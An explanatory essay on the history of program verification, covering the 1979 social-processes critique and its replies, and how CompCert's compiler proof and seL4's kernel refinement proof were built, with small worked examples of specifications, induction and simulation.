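# How seL4 and CompCert changed beliefs about software verification, and whether alignment research needs a similar demonstration

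## What is a proof of a program, and why did many experts doubt that large ones were possible?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its designers intended. Programmers usually gain confidence in a program by running it on sample inputs and reading its code. Verifiers instead write down in a formal logic what the program must do, and then prove that it does so for every input. Researchers took up the idea in the 1960s with high hopes, but for decades they managed it only for small programs.

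In the 2000s two teams completed proofs of programs at a size that many experts had thought impractical. One team verified CompCert, a compiler, which is a program that translates code (here C) into instructions for a processor. The other verified seL4, an operating system's kernel, the part that runs with full control of the hardware. Their history bears on a choice in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers could work toward one complete demonstration or many smaller results.

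### A very small program, proved

Suppose someone writes a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers:

```
max(a, b):
    if a >= b then return a
    else return b
```

Before anyone can prove anything about it, someone has to state what it is for. A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do. Here, for any inputs a and b, the result r must satisfy

r ≥ a, r ≥ b, and (r = a or r = b).

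A tester tries max(3, 5), max(5, 3), max(4, 4) and perhaps a few negative numbers, and compares the results with what she expects. If the inputs are 32-bit numbers, a common size in C, there are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, about 18 billion billion. A computer trying a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to test them all. So testers try only a sample, and they can miss errors in the rest. Suppose the programmer had written the comparison as a − b ≥ 0, which looks equivalent. That version passes all the tests above. But a 32-bit number cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and on most machines a larger result wraps round to a negative one. If a is two billion and b is minus two billion, the difference comes out as −294,967,296, and the function returns b, the smaller number.

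A proof does not need to sample inputs. Either a ≥ b or b > a. If a ≥ b, the function returns a, so r = a. Then r ≥ a, r ≥ b by assumption, and r is one of the two inputs. If b > a, the function returns b, and the same reasoning applies with a and b swapped. These two cases cover all 18 billion billion pairs, so they establish functional correctness, the property that a program behaves as its specification says on every possible input. Many verification projects prove weaker properties, such as that a program never accesses memory it shouldn't.

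A proof on paper is enough for a three-line function. Proofs about large systems are long, detailed and repetitive, and people are bad at that kind of work, as Klein points out in *Operating System Verification*, a survey he wrote while working on the seL4 proof. Verifiers therefore write formal proofs in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step, such as Isabelle/HOL, HOL4 or Coq (now called Rocq). The person supplies the ideas, the assistant fills in some of the routine steps, and the result is a machine-checked proof.

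The proof then depends on the assistant, which is itself a program and may have bugs. In Isabelle and similar assistants, only a small core of code can create theorems, so an error elsewhere cannot turn a false statement into a theorem. Other assistants write out the complete proof so that a separate, very small program can recheck it. Klein considers the correctness of the proofs themselves "essentially a solved problem" and thinks the remaining risks lie outside them.

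The trusted computing base is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. For max, it includes the core of the proof assistant, the compiler, the processor and the formal definition of the programming language, which specifies what "≥" and "return" do. If numbers in that definition are unlimited in size, as they are in mathematics, then a − b ≥ 0 means the same as a ≥ b, and the proof assistant will accept a proof that the faulty version of max is correct. Every step of that proof is valid, but the result doesn't apply to real machines, where numbers have a limited size.

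The specification is also part of the trusted computing base, and if it is wrong, the proof doesn't show that the program does what was intended. If we left out the third condition, that r must be one of the two inputs, a function that ignores its inputs and always returns 2,147,483,647 would satisfy the other conditions, and a proof assistant would certify it. Real mistakes are subtler. Klein warns about formulas that differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is", such as "for every user there is a password" and "there is a password that works for every user". He writes that a proof can show that a program was built correctly, but not that it was the right program to build. To check that, he recommends using testing and inspection alongside proof.

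### The case against

The best-known attack on program verification came from three computer scientists, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that verifiers, who wanted programming to become more like mathematics, had misunderstood what mathematicians do. Mathematicians almost never write formal deductions. They write arguments to persuade other mathematicians, who come to trust a theorem gradually. Its discoverer explains it to colleagues at a blackboard and writes it up if they find it interesting. Referees read it, and others restate it in their own terms, generalise it, use it in further proofs and connect it with other fields. After enough of this, the community treats the theorem as true.

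De Millo and colleagues cited several cases in which a proof alone settled little. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture was accepted for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. More recently, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then produced a proof that agreed with the Americans, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider. De Millo and colleagues concluded that mathematicians' errors do come to light, but through the work of other mathematicians rather than through formal logic.

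Nobody does any of this for the verification of a program. Such a proof runs to dozens of pages even for a tiny program, and it is shallow, consisting mostly of chains of substitutions. No one will explain it to a friend or borrow an idea from it. They argued that it therefore can never gain credibility gradually, and people must either take it on faith or not believe it at all.

The argument assumes that people can trust a proof only if people read it, and this assumption mattered a great deal later. De Millo and colleagues considered having a machine check the proof instead. They thought a fully automatic verifier was out of the question, and they disliked the idea even if someone could build one. They imagined a programmer who feeds in 300 lines and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". He would know that the program matched its specification, but not whether it was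 safe or what happened outside the limits its designers had in mind. Worse, he might stop taking precautions. They cited the designers of Euclid, a language made for verification, who had written that they made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected all Euclid programs to be verified. De Millo and colleagues called this the Titanic effect.

They also raised what they called a fundamental logical objection. What people want from a program is informal and the program is formal, so getting from one to the other must involve an informal step that no proof covers. The max example with its third condition missing illustrates this. The objection is correct, and no later result has removed it.

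De Millo and colleagues accepted that people could prove small algorithms, and noted that people had done so long before there were computers, but they denied that these proofs would add up to a proof of a large system. Supporters of verification admitted that they had so far proved only small programs, such as FIND, which picks out an element of a given rank from a list, and GCD, which computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. They expected to move on to bigger ones because big systems consist of small algorithms, so the proof of the whole would be the sum of the proofs of the parts. De Millo and colleagues named this the scaling-up argument and thought it the only attractive defence of verification.

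De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that production software consists mostly of things other than algorithms. They repeated an unsourced estimate that more than half of it is user interfaces and error messages. An algorithm's specification is short and can stay the same for centuries, while a real system's may be as long as the system itself and change daily. Computing the payroll of the French national railway, for example, required more than 3,000 pay rates. They added that the specification of any reasonable compiler or operating system fills volumes that no one believes to be complete. The CompCert and seL4 teams later chose these two kinds of program. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis considered the gap between algorithms and real systems a difference in kind. They also noted that changing one line can wreck a program, so they saw no reason to expect a proof of one version to help with the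 next.

By then, some verifiers had narrowed their claim, saying the labour was justified only for a few crucial systems, such as air-traffic control or missiles. The three rejected even this, because high stakes did not weaken their belief in the "basic impossibility of verifying any system large enough and flexible enough" for real work.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis gave three reasons for thinking it impossible to verify large programs. The first came from logic, where some short statements are known to need extremely long formal proofs. They cited a calculation that a computer able to decide all formulas of a thousand bits in one simple theory would have to fill the observable universe. The second was that, in their experience, nobody would read the proofs. The third was that by 1979 no one had verified a single working system, not even a program that printed real cheques, which made them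 doubt that there would ever be many. One verified system would answer the third argument, but the second could still hold after a hundred finished proofs. They allowed that they might turn out "wholly wrong" and asked colleagues not to bet on one approach.

DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had sounded more hopeful two years earlier, in the 1977 conference version, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They already held that verification, as people then understood it, was bound to fail, but they ended the introduction by saying there was "every reason to believe" that social mechanisms could bring it closer to real mathematics.

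### The replies

That conference version drew a furious note from Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of proving programs correct. In *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages* he called the paper "very ugly" and its opening claim "obviously wrong", since, he said, everyone knew of cases in which a proof had greatly increased their confidence in a program. He was right about small programs, but the dispute was mainly about large ones.

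Of the eleven letters that Communications of the ACM published in November 1979 as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, nine agreed wholly or mostly with the paper. The letters may not represent the journal's readers, but several of the writers made or managed software for a living. Richard Hill, who had worked on statistical and econometric software for ten years, could not recall one occasion when a proof of correctness would have been useful. He wrote that adequate testing found the ordinary bugs, and that the expensive errors were in specifications, where a proof does not help. He would rather have a program with two bugs now than a perfect one next year. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations that spent 48 percent of their staff hours on maintenance and enhancement. Only 17 percent of that maintenance and enhancement time went on emergency fixes and routine debugging.

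Two letters defended verification. In one, Leslie Lamport, then at SRI International, compared programmers who only test their programs to geometers before Euclid, who could only check a theorem on a few diagrams. He wrote that an unproved program is a conjecture, and he did not believe that "a general election" decides whether a theorem is correct. He asked only that the journal require people who published programs to convince readers that the programs were correct, by the ordinary standard of mathematicians. This would not require formal logic.

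W. D. Maurer of George Washington University replied nearly quotation by quotation. He agreed that the step from informal requirements to a formal specification cannot be proved, but said the field already accepted this. Software needs both a correct program, which can be proved, and a correct specification, which cannot. He answered the objection that nobody would read the proofs by comparing verifiers to compilers. Nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces; people trust the compiler instead, and he hoped they would come to trust verifiers in the same way. He answered the argument that deciding some formulas would take a universe-sized computer by noting that a limit on deciding all formulas does not stop anyone from proving a particular one.

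Maurer's answer on scale was more technical. Once someone has proved that a subroutine delivers a stated result whenever its entry conditions hold, any program that calls it can rely on that statement without a new proof of the subroutine. A program with n subroutines then needs n + 1 separate proofs. If a programmer changes one subroutine carefully, the statements about the others still hold, so the proof changes somewhat more than the program does, but not vastly more. This answers the claim that small proofs cannot add up, but Maurer conceded that the method worked cleanly only for the simpler ways of passing data to subroutines, and he had no large example to show. He wrote that program correctness had gone "from being impossible to being merely hideously expensive", and he offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program for about $10,000, while admitting that this was not cost-effective.

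De Millo, Lipton and Perlis replied that Lamport and Maurer could not tell algorithms from programs. Maurer had described solving a puzzle about an eleven-line sorting program while driving home, and turning back in excitement to tell his colleague. The three thought this proved their own point, because no one would do the same for a report generator buried in an accounting package. They also wrote that there was "absolutely no objective evidence" that verification did as well as even ad hoc testing, only the testimony of verifiers. Their demand for evidence was fair, and nobody in the exchange could meet it.

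Thirty years later, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) revisited the dispute as supporters of verification in *Social processes, program verification and all that*. They agreed that mathematics and programming are social activities and saw no conflict between that and formal proof. A traditional proof, they argued, both certifies that a statement is true and explains why. A proof assistant can take over the certifying and leave the explaining to people, so people no longer have to read the proof to know that the statement is true. They still have to read the specification, and if it is as long as the program, part of the 1979 complaint still applies.

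### Kernels in the 1970s and 1980s

Meanwhile a few groups were trying to verify operating-system kernels, and their results gave the sceptics little reason to reconsider. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, described the kernel of a secure version of Unix at several levels of detail and set out to connect the levels by refinement, a proof that the more abstract description allows everything the more detailed one can do. After four to five person-years, the team had finished about 90 percent of the specifications and about 20 percent of the code proofs, which it called painful and tedious. The Provably Secure Operating System project ran from 1973 to 1983 and produced a seventeen-layer design but only a few illustrative proofs. In the late 1980s William Bevier did verify a kernel, Kit, all the way down to machine instructions, and by Klein's account it was the first to deserve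 the label "formally verified". But Kit had only about 300 instructions, ran a fixed number of tasks, and had no virtual memory or file system. A modern microkernel, which keeps only the functions that must run with full hardware privilege, has around 10,000 lines of C. No one seriously attempted a larger verification for more than a decade after Kit.

### Possible, affordable, worth doing

In a talk to a verification workshop shortly before the seL4 proof was complete, Heiser (2008) asked whether an operating system can be verified, whether this can be done for one fit for real use, and whether the cost is reasonable. These questions are better than the one people argued about in 1979, because "verification cannot work" could mean at least three things: that proving a large, real program correct was impossible, that it was too expensive, or that it was not worth doing.

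People can hold any of these views without the others. Maurer thought such proofs were possible but, for the time being, too expensive. Hill did not dispute that they were possible but thought they addressed the wrong errors. De Millo and colleagues denied both that they were possible and that they were worthwhile, and emphasized the second point more in their reply to the letters. Klein was more optimistic. He held that for low-level code of around 10,000 lines, proof could even cost less than traditional methods, though his own project was unfinished when he wrote this.

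Different evidence bears on each. One finished proof of a realistic system is enough to change beliefs about whether such proofs are possible, at least for systems of that size and type. Beliefs about cost should change more slowly, since the first team pays for tools and mistakes that later teams may avoid, but may also be unusually talented. Whether a proof is worth doing depends on what testing would have found for the same money, and on how much of the trouble was in the specification. Hill's objection could still hold no matter how many proofs are completed.

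## What did CompCert prove, and how?

Verifiers almost always prove things about source code, but a processor runs what a compiler makes of that code, and a compiler bug can invalidate the whole proof. To guard against this, some companies that write safety-critical software switched off all compiler optimisations and had people review the generated instructions by hand. Xavier Leroy, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, set out with a few colleagues to prove a compiler correct instead. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* described the result in 2009, after about five years of work. CompCert translates a large subset of C into instructions for the PowerPC, a processor popular in avionics, with a machine-checked proof that the instructions behave as the C program prescribes.

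### The theorem

This property is semantic preservation. A program either stops, runs for ever or "goes wrong" by performing an operation with no defined result, such as reading past the end of an array. Leroy calls this outcome, together with the record of the program's inputs and outputs, its observable behaviour. He writes S ⇓ B when the source program S can run with behaviour B, and C ⇓ B for the compiled program C.

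One might simply require S and C to have the same behaviours, but that is too strict. The C standard lets a compiler choose among several orders for evaluating the parts of an expression, so the compiled program may show only one of the behaviours that the source allows. Optimisers also delete computations whose results nobody uses. If one of these was a division by zero, the source program goes wrong and the compiled one doesn't, and no user would complain. The theorem therefore reads as follows, for all S and C and every behaviour B other than going wrong:

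Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B ⟹ C ⇓ B

Here Comp is the compiler, and Comp(S) = OK(C) means that it accepted S and produced C. In words, if compilation succeeds and the source program has a behaviour that does not go wrong, the compiled program has that behaviour too.

Both conditions limit what a user gets. The theorem rules out a compiler that silently produces wrong code, but as Leroy points out, a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. Only trying CompCert on real programs can show that it accepts useful ones. The theorem also does not cover a source program that can read outside its arrays, so somebody has to show separately that the source is safe. But Clight, CompCert's version of C, defines some things that the C standard leaves undefined, including the result when a signed number grows too large. The faulty max function that compares a − b with 0 therefore has a defined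 behaviour in Clight, and the theorem guarantees that the compiled version will return the wrong number whenever the source does.

The formula guarantees that the compiled code C does whatever the source program S does. Users need the converse, that C does nothing S would not do. Leroy gets this from a separate proof that his PowerPC assembly language is deterministic, so that a program facing the same inputs can do only one thing. Since C does what S does and can do only one thing, it does nothing else. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy 2009) explains that he took this approach because a proof that follows the source program's execution step by step is generally easier than one that starts from the compiled code and works back. Anyone who has proved that a source program's observable behaviour meets its specification then knows that the compiled program meets it too, without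 a new proof for each compiled program.

### Where the proof starts and stops

A compiler first reads a program's text and builds a tree that represents its structure. CompCert's 2009 theorem covers the translation from that tree to a similar tree of PowerPC assembly instructions. The parser, type-checker and simplifier that build the first tree had no proof. Neither did the code that prints the final tree as text, nor the system's assembler and linker, which turn the text into a file the machine can run. When testers later ran compilers on random C programs generated by a tool called Csmith, the errors they found in CompCert were outside the proved part.

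Clight also left out parts of C, such as `goto` and functions with a variable number of arguments. Leroy assumed unlimited memory, but compiled code may need more stack space than the source program appears to, because the compiler sometimes has to move variables from registers to memory. A compiled program can therefore run out of stack and crash when, according to the theorem, it should finish.

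According to Leroy, the trusted computing base still contains the unproved stages, the formal definitions of Clight and PowerPC assembly, the tools that turn the Coq development into an executable compiler, and Coq itself. He worried least about Coq. He thought the definitions the most delicate part, because no proof can establish that a formal definition of C agrees with the published standard and with what programmers expect. This is the logical objection of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, now applied to two language definitions that experts can read and test instead of the whole compiler.

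### A compiler small enough to prove here

The first published compiler proof, from 1967, was for a compiler that translated arithmetic expressions into code for a stack machine. Researchers checked the proof by computer in 1972, and a simplified version fits on a page.

An expression is either a number or a sum of two expressions. The machine keeps a stack of numbers and has two instructions. "push n" puts n on top of the stack, and "add" removes the top two numbers and puts their sum there. The compiler is two lines long:

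```
compile(n)       = push n
compile(e1 + e2) = compile(e1); compile(e2); add
```

For 2 + (3 + 4), it produces push 2, push 3, push 4, add, add. The stack, written with the top number first, goes through [2], [3, 2], [4, 3, 2], [7, 2] and [9].

Let value(e) be the ordinary arithmetic value of e, and let run(p, s) be the stack that remains after the machine runs the instructions p starting from the stack s. The empty stack is []. The correctness theorem says that for every expression e,

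run(compile(e), []) = [value(e)].

There are infinitely many expressions, so the natural method is induction. We prove the statement for a number, and then for a sum, assuming it holds for the two parts. The case of a number is easy because push n turns the empty stack into [n]. For e1 + e2, the machine first runs compile(e1) on the empty stack, which by assumption leaves [value(e1)]. Then it runs compile(e2). Although the theorem is true, the proof can't continue here, because the assumption about e2 covers only runs that start from an empty stack, and this stack already contains value(e1). In the example, the code for 3 + 4 starts with a 2 on the stack.

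The way out is to prove more. Write v :: s for the stack s with v added on top. The stronger lemma says that for every expression e and every stack s,

run(compile(e), s) = value(e) :: s.

For a number, push n turns s into n :: s. For a sum, compile(e1) turns any stack s into value(e1) :: s. The assumption about e2 now covers every stack, including this one, so compile(e2) leaves value(e2) :: value(e1) :: s. Then add replaces the top two numbers with their sum, which gives value(e1 + e2) :: s, as the lemma requires. Taking the empty stack for s gives the original theorem.

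A human reader would accept that argument, but a proof assistant requires a little more. The argument relies on the fact that running p followed by q gives the same result as running q on the stack p leaves, which needs its own short induction. The definition of run must also cover what add does when the stack holds fewer than two numbers, although the compiler never produces code that reaches that case.

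The stronger lemma is easier to prove because it gives us a stronger induction hypothesis. In CompCert, too, much of the difficulty was in finding the right statement to prove.

### From one pass to fourteen

CompCert splits compilation into 14 passes through 8 intermediate languages, so that no single proof has to handle the whole translation from C to PowerPC instructions at once. An early pass uses the operand types to determine which kind of addition each "+" means. Others choose instructions, lay the code out as a graph of steps, assign registers, and turn the graph back into a list. Each language has a formal definition, and each pass has its own proof of semantic preservation.

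The proofs for the individual passes then combine easily. If one pass turns S into I, the next turns I into C, and both preserve behaviour, then C preserves the behaviour of S. If either pass reports an error, the combined compiler reports one too. This is close to Maurer's argument about subroutines, though he had no example as large as CompCert. To make it work, Leroy had to define an entire language between each pair of consecutive passes. Many of these languages differ only slightly from their neighbours, but he found it more convenient to define each one separately than to treat them as subsets of a few general ones.

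Each pass has a simulation proof. A running program's state includes its current place in the code, the values of its variables and the contents of its memory. The proof uses a relation between states of the original program and states of the translated one. It shows that the two programs' starting states are related, and that whenever two states are related and the original program takes a step, the translated program can take matching steps, with the same inputs and outputs, to a related state. If related final states also give the same result, the two programs match from beginning to end.

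In the simplest case, each step of the original program corresponds to one step of the translated program. When a pass adds instructions, one original step may correspond to several translated ones. When it removes instructions, one original step may correspond to none. If the original program loops forever without input or output, a proof could then match each of its steps with no step at all, even if the translated program had stopped. Leroy rules this out by assigning each state a measure, such as a whole number, that must get smaller every time the original program takes a step and the translated program doesn't. A whole number can't shrink forever, so the translated program must eventually take a step. For one pass, he used trial and error to find a measure that worked, which was a pair of numbers based on the size of the code still to run.

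Register allocation shows how much depends on the relation. The code before this pass uses as many temporary variables as it likes, but the processor has a small, fixed number of registers. The pass assigns each variable a register, or a place in memory if none is free. Take this fragment:

```
x = 1
y = 2
z = x + y
return z * y
```

The program doesn't use x after the third line, so z can reuse its register. The pass might put x and z in register R1 and y in R2. Leroy requires a variable to have the same value as its register only while the variable is live, meaning that the program may still use its current value. After the third line, x is still 1 in the original program while R1 contains 3, but x is dead, and y and z both match their registers. Requiring every variable to match its register at all times would forbid any sharing of registers.

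He writes that once he had that relation, the rest of the proof was a routine check of cases. He also found that the textbook rules for deciding which variables are live, and which ones may share a register, are exactly the minimal conditions that keep the relation true. The proof therefore contains an explanation of why a standard algorithm is correct, although De Millo and colleagues had thought proofs of programs too shallow to yield ideas. He reported that steps that compiler textbooks treat as obvious were often surprisingly hard to prove.

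### Unproved code with a proved checker

Leroy proved only some parts of register allocation in this way. To decide where to store each variable, the compiler builds a graph with a line between any two variables that can't share a register. It then gives each variable a "colour", meaning a register or a place in memory, so that no two connected variables have the same colour. Finding a good colouring is hard, and CompCert uses a heuristic by George and Appel that is difficult to prove correct.

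The heuristic therefore runs as ordinary, unproved code, and a small checker, written and proved correct in Coq, examines its answer. The checker confirms that variables joined by a line in the graph have different places, that no variable is in a hardware register it conflicts with, and that whole numbers and floating-point numbers go to places of the right kind. If the heuristic had put y and z from the example in the same register, the checker would find the line between them and compilation would stop with an error. If the check succeeds, the colouring is safe however the heuristic found it.

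This technique is called translation validation. In general, an unproved compiler Comp turns S into C, and a validator examines both programs. The validator needs one proof, that whenever Validate(S, C) = true, C preserves the behaviour of S. Leroy then defines a new compiler:

Comp′(S) = OK(C) if Comp(S) = OK(C) and Validate(S, C) = true; otherwise Error

Comp′ has the same guarantee as a compiler proved line by line. A bug in the unproved part can only make compilation fail. If the step is an optional optimisation, the compiler can continue with the code from before that step. Engineers can also change the heuristic without changing any proof.

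No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so validators have to be cautious and may reject a correct translation. Leroy judged the technique particularly effective for advanced optimisations and less so for plain translation steps, which he mostly proved directly. It is useful when checking an answer is much simpler than finding one.

### Size, effort and speed

Most of CompCert is written in Coq's own programming language, so Leroy could reason about the compiler's code directly. Coq then translates this code into Caml, a conventional programming language, and an ordinary Caml compiler produces the executable.

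The whole development came to about 42,000 lines of Coq and took roughly 3 person-years. The compiler's algorithms make up 14 percent of those lines and the definitions of the languages 10 percent. The other 76 percent is proof, more than five lines for every line of compiler. The UCLA group had put more person-years into its unfinished kernel proof. The comparison suggests that a small group could now finish such a project, but it is weak evidence about which team was more efficient, because a kernel is a different kind of program and proof assistants had improved.

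Moving CompCert to another processor also gave some evidence of how much work changes require. Leroy adapted the back end, the passes from a simple intermediate language down to assembly code, to the ARM processor in about three weeks, and needed three more weeks to reorganise the proof so that other processors would fit in later. About three quarters of the original 37,500 lines did not depend on the processor. So the proof of one version helped a great deal with the next, contrary to what De Millo and colleagues expected, although the same people did both.

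Leroy compared the speed of CompCert's compiled code with that of GCC 4.0.1, a widely used free C compiler, on a PowerPC machine. CompCert's code ran more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code. On average, it was 7 percent slower than GCC's code at the first level of optimisation and 12 percent slower at the second. Results varied a lot between programs. Compared with GCC's first level, CompCert's code took a third longer on an encryption program and a third less time on a virtual machine interpreter. Leroy had to assemble the test programs himself, because the standard ones used parts of C that CompCert did not support, and he called the set too small for definite conclusions. Still, he judged the performance adequate for critical embedded software, which was his goal. He described CompCert as an unremarkable compiler, built from textbook methods of the early 1990s.

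### Why a compiler suited a first flagship project

CompCert's specification is the single formula above, given definitions of the two languages, whereas De Millo and colleagues had expected a compiler's specification to fill volumes. Clight's definition takes 1,100 lines of Coq, and the one for PowerPC assembly takes about half that. Both rest on further definitions of machine arithmetic and memory. Readers can understand the theorem without knowing the intermediate languages, which no longer appear in it once the passes are combined. They also don't need to know about graph colouring or any of the optimisations, although these make a compiler complicated.

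So the proof replaced something long and intricate with something much shorter to check. This doesn't work for every program. A specification of the French railway's payroll program would have to list every pay rate, so checking it might be about as much work as checking the program.

A compiler was a good target for other reasons too. Compilers were already divided into passes, so Leroy did not have to invent a way to divide the proof. Researchers had been proving small compilers correct for forty years. One proof also applies whenever anyone compiles a program with CompCert, which makes the effort easier to justify. CompCert is therefore strong evidence that people can verify large programs with short specifications, but weaker evidence about the programs the 1979 critics cared about most.

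### CompCert now

The developers have since extended the proof. They added a register allocator based on validation in 2013. According to the CompCert project's site, they added a verified parser in 2014, a verified type-checker in 2015 and a formal treatment of separately compiled files in 2016. *Module Compiler*, the source file that joins CompCert's passes together, now includes function inlining and dead-code removal. Version 3.17, released in February 2026, compiles almost all of the 2011 C standard for ARM, PowerPC, RISC-V and x86 processors.

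AbsInt, a German company, has sold and supported the compiler since 2014. In March 2026 the project announced that CompCert had qualified for use on a flight computer for the ATR 42 and 72, two regional airliners. It described this as the first time that developers of critical avionics software could claim credit towards certification for using a compiler.

The theorem has also changed a little. In CompCert's current manual, the compiled program's behaviour "improves on one of the allowed observable behaviors" of the source, wording that covers cases like the deleted division by zero. The main theorem still starts after parsing and type-checking and ends before the assembler and linker.

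## What did seL4 prove, and what did it take?

Leroy could state CompCert's theorem in one line because a compiler only has to preserve what a program already means. A kernel has no source program to preserve, so somebody has to write down what it should do when a program asks for memory, sends a message or tries to break in. In 2005, Tuch, Klein and Heiser argued in *OS Verification -- Now!* that kernels had become small enough, and proof assistants good enough, to attempt to verify a kernel in real use.

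### The pilot and the estimate

The three worked in Sydney, at National ICT Australia and the University of New South Wales. They set out to verify L4, a microkernel of about 10,000 lines that industry already used. They considered the project high-risk and began with a pilot on what they thought was L4's most complex subsystem, which lets programs share pages of memory and take them back. This subsystem made up about 5 percent of the code. The team specified a large part of it in Isabelle/HOL and verified an implementation with a reduced set of functions. This took about 1.5 person-years and produced about 14,000 lines of specification and proof. They also found ambiguities in L4's manual and places where the kernel behaved differently from its documentation, one of which could have become a security problem.

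If the rest of the kernel had taken as much work per line as the pilot, the whole proof would have taken 30 person-years and 280,000 lines. Tuch and colleagues estimated about 20 person-years, including tool development. They did not publish a calculation, but some of the pilot's work would not need repeating, such as comparing methods, proving a general refinement technique and writing papers. They estimated that writing a fast L4 would take 5 to 10 person-years, so the proof would take two to four times as much effort as writing the kernel.

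Four years later Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported that the proof was about 200,000 lines long and had taken about 20 person-years, including the tools. According to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the project, the total was about 25 person-years including design, documentation and programming. The 2005 estimate was also 20 person-years and covered only the proof and its tools, so the first figure is the fair comparison. Some of the estimate's accuracy was probably luck, because it was for L4 and the team instead verified seL4, a new member of the L4 family. They designed seL4 themselves and could change it whenever a proof became too hard.

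### One scheduler, described three times

Like other microkernels, seL4 provides only a few services. It runs threads, which are separate sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor. It also controls which memory each program can use and passes messages between programs. A program can act on an object only if it holds a capability, a token that grants specific rights to that object. Device drivers run outside the kernel as ordinary programs.

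The team described this kernel at three levels of detail. At the top is the abstract specification, written by hand in Isabelle/HOL, which defines what each operation does without saying how. Its description of the scheduler, the part that chooses which thread runs next, amounts to this:

```
schedule:
    either  switch to any runnable thread
    or      switch to the idle thread
```

The idle thread does nothing and runs when there is no other work. The specification deliberately leaves the choice of which thread to run to the implementation.

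The next level down is the executable specification, which fixes the algorithm and the data structures. The programmers wrote it as a prototype in Haskell, a language in which programs resemble mathematical definitions, and a tool translated it into Isabelle/HOL. Here each priority has a queue of threads:

```
schedule:
    for each priority, from highest to lowest:
        for each thread in that priority's queue:
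            if the thread is runnable: switch to it and stop
            otherwise: remove it from the queue
    if no queue has a runnable thread: switch to the idle thread
```

The lowest level is the C code, in which a queue is a chain of records in memory, each pointing to its neighbours. Many functions have to keep these chains in order. One of them changes a thread's priority, and in simplified form it does the following:

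```
setPriority(thread, new):
    if thread is marked as queued:
        old = thread.priority
        remove thread from queue[old]
        if thread is runnable: add it to queue[new]
        otherwise: mark it as not queued
    thread.priority = new
```

Suppose thread A has priority 5 and thread B priority 3, and both are runnable. Thread C has priority 7 and is waiting for a message, but is still in the queue for priority 7. The abstract specification allows the kernel to run A, B or the idle thread. The executable specification looks at priority 7 first, removes C from the queue because C can't run, and goes on to priority 5, where it picks A, one of the choices the abstract specification allows.

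Refinement requires this in every case. The team proved it by simulation, as Leroy had, with a relation R between abstract states σ and detailed states s. Every step of the detailed system must match a permitted step of the abstract one:

if R(σ, s) and s → s′, then there is some σ′ with σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′)

The seL4 proof starts from the more detailed system, so it directly shows that the system does nothing its specification forbids. Leroy's simulation ran the other way, from the source program to the compiled code, and needed an extra proof of determinism to reach the same kind of result. Because the seL4 proof doesn't rely on determinism, it can handle a specification that leaves choices open.

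The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. For the scheduler's queues, the relation between the C code and the executable specification requires that following the pointers in memory yields exactly the executable specification's list of threads. If a programmer moved the last line of `setPriority` to the top, `old` would already hold the new priority. Changing A's priority from 5 to 2 would then make the function try to remove A from queue 2 while A was in queue 5. A test that only read A's priority afterwards would pass, but the refinement proof would fail because the pointers in memory would no longer match the lists.

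The abstract scheduler also permits a kernel that always runs the idle thread, much as CompCert's theorem permits a compiler that rejects every program. The executable specification rules this out by fixing the order of priorities, and the C code refines that specification too. But someone who wants to know that urgent threads run first has to read the longer specification.

### What the theorem gives, and where the effort went

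The proof allows user programs to change the memory they can reach in any way, so it covers buggy and malicious programs. Klein and colleagues conclude that, if the proof's assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel, make it loop forever or subvert it with malformed arguments. Any property of the form "if P holds before a call, Q holds after it" that is proved for the abstract specification is also true of the C code.

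Most of the labour went into invariants, which are statements about the kernel's data that hold before and after every operation. The team proved more than 150. In the refinement from the abstract to the executable specification, invariants took about 80 percent of the effort, and matching the two descriptions took the rest. Some invariants are simple, such as the rule that every queue entry is a real thread. Invariants took so much work because the team had to show that no operation in the kernel breaks them.

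The invariants for reusing memory show why they are worth the trouble. Before the kernel can turn a block of memory to a new purpose, it must be sure that nothing still refers to an object in that block. Searching all of memory would be slow. Instead, seL4 keeps a tree that records which capability came from which, and checks whether the capability for the block has any descendants there. Three invariants make this one check sufficient:

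- Any object that contains references to others has a capability to it somewhere.
- Any capability to an object inside the block is a descendant of the block's own capability.
- If an object x refers to an object y, then y contains a reference that leads back to x.

If the block's capability has no descendants, the second invariant implies that no capability to any object in the block exists. The first invariant then implies that those objects contain no references. The third invariant would require an object referred to from outside the block to contain a reference back, so there are no outside references either. The kernel can therefore safely reuse the memory after one quick comparison.

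### Designing for proof without losing speed

Other kernel verification projects had produced much slower kernels. According to Klein and colleagues, the simplifications the UCLA team needed made its kernel about ten times slower. Verisoft, a project from the same period as seL4 that aimed to verify everything from the processor up to the applications, accepted a slowdown of about a hundred times. L4 users would not have accepted either slowdown, because almost everything in a microkernel system depends on fast messages between programs.

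The Haskell prototype was the main compromise between speed and proof. Kernel programmers like to start from the hardware and verifiers from a simple model, but both groups could read Haskell. The programmers connected the prototype to a simulated processor and ran real programs on it. They then rewrote it by hand in C, because Haskell programs need more supporting code than all of seL4, as well as automatic memory clean-up that is unsuitable for real-time systems. Translating the prototype into C automatically would have simplified the proof, but the team would have lost most chances to tune the code for speed.

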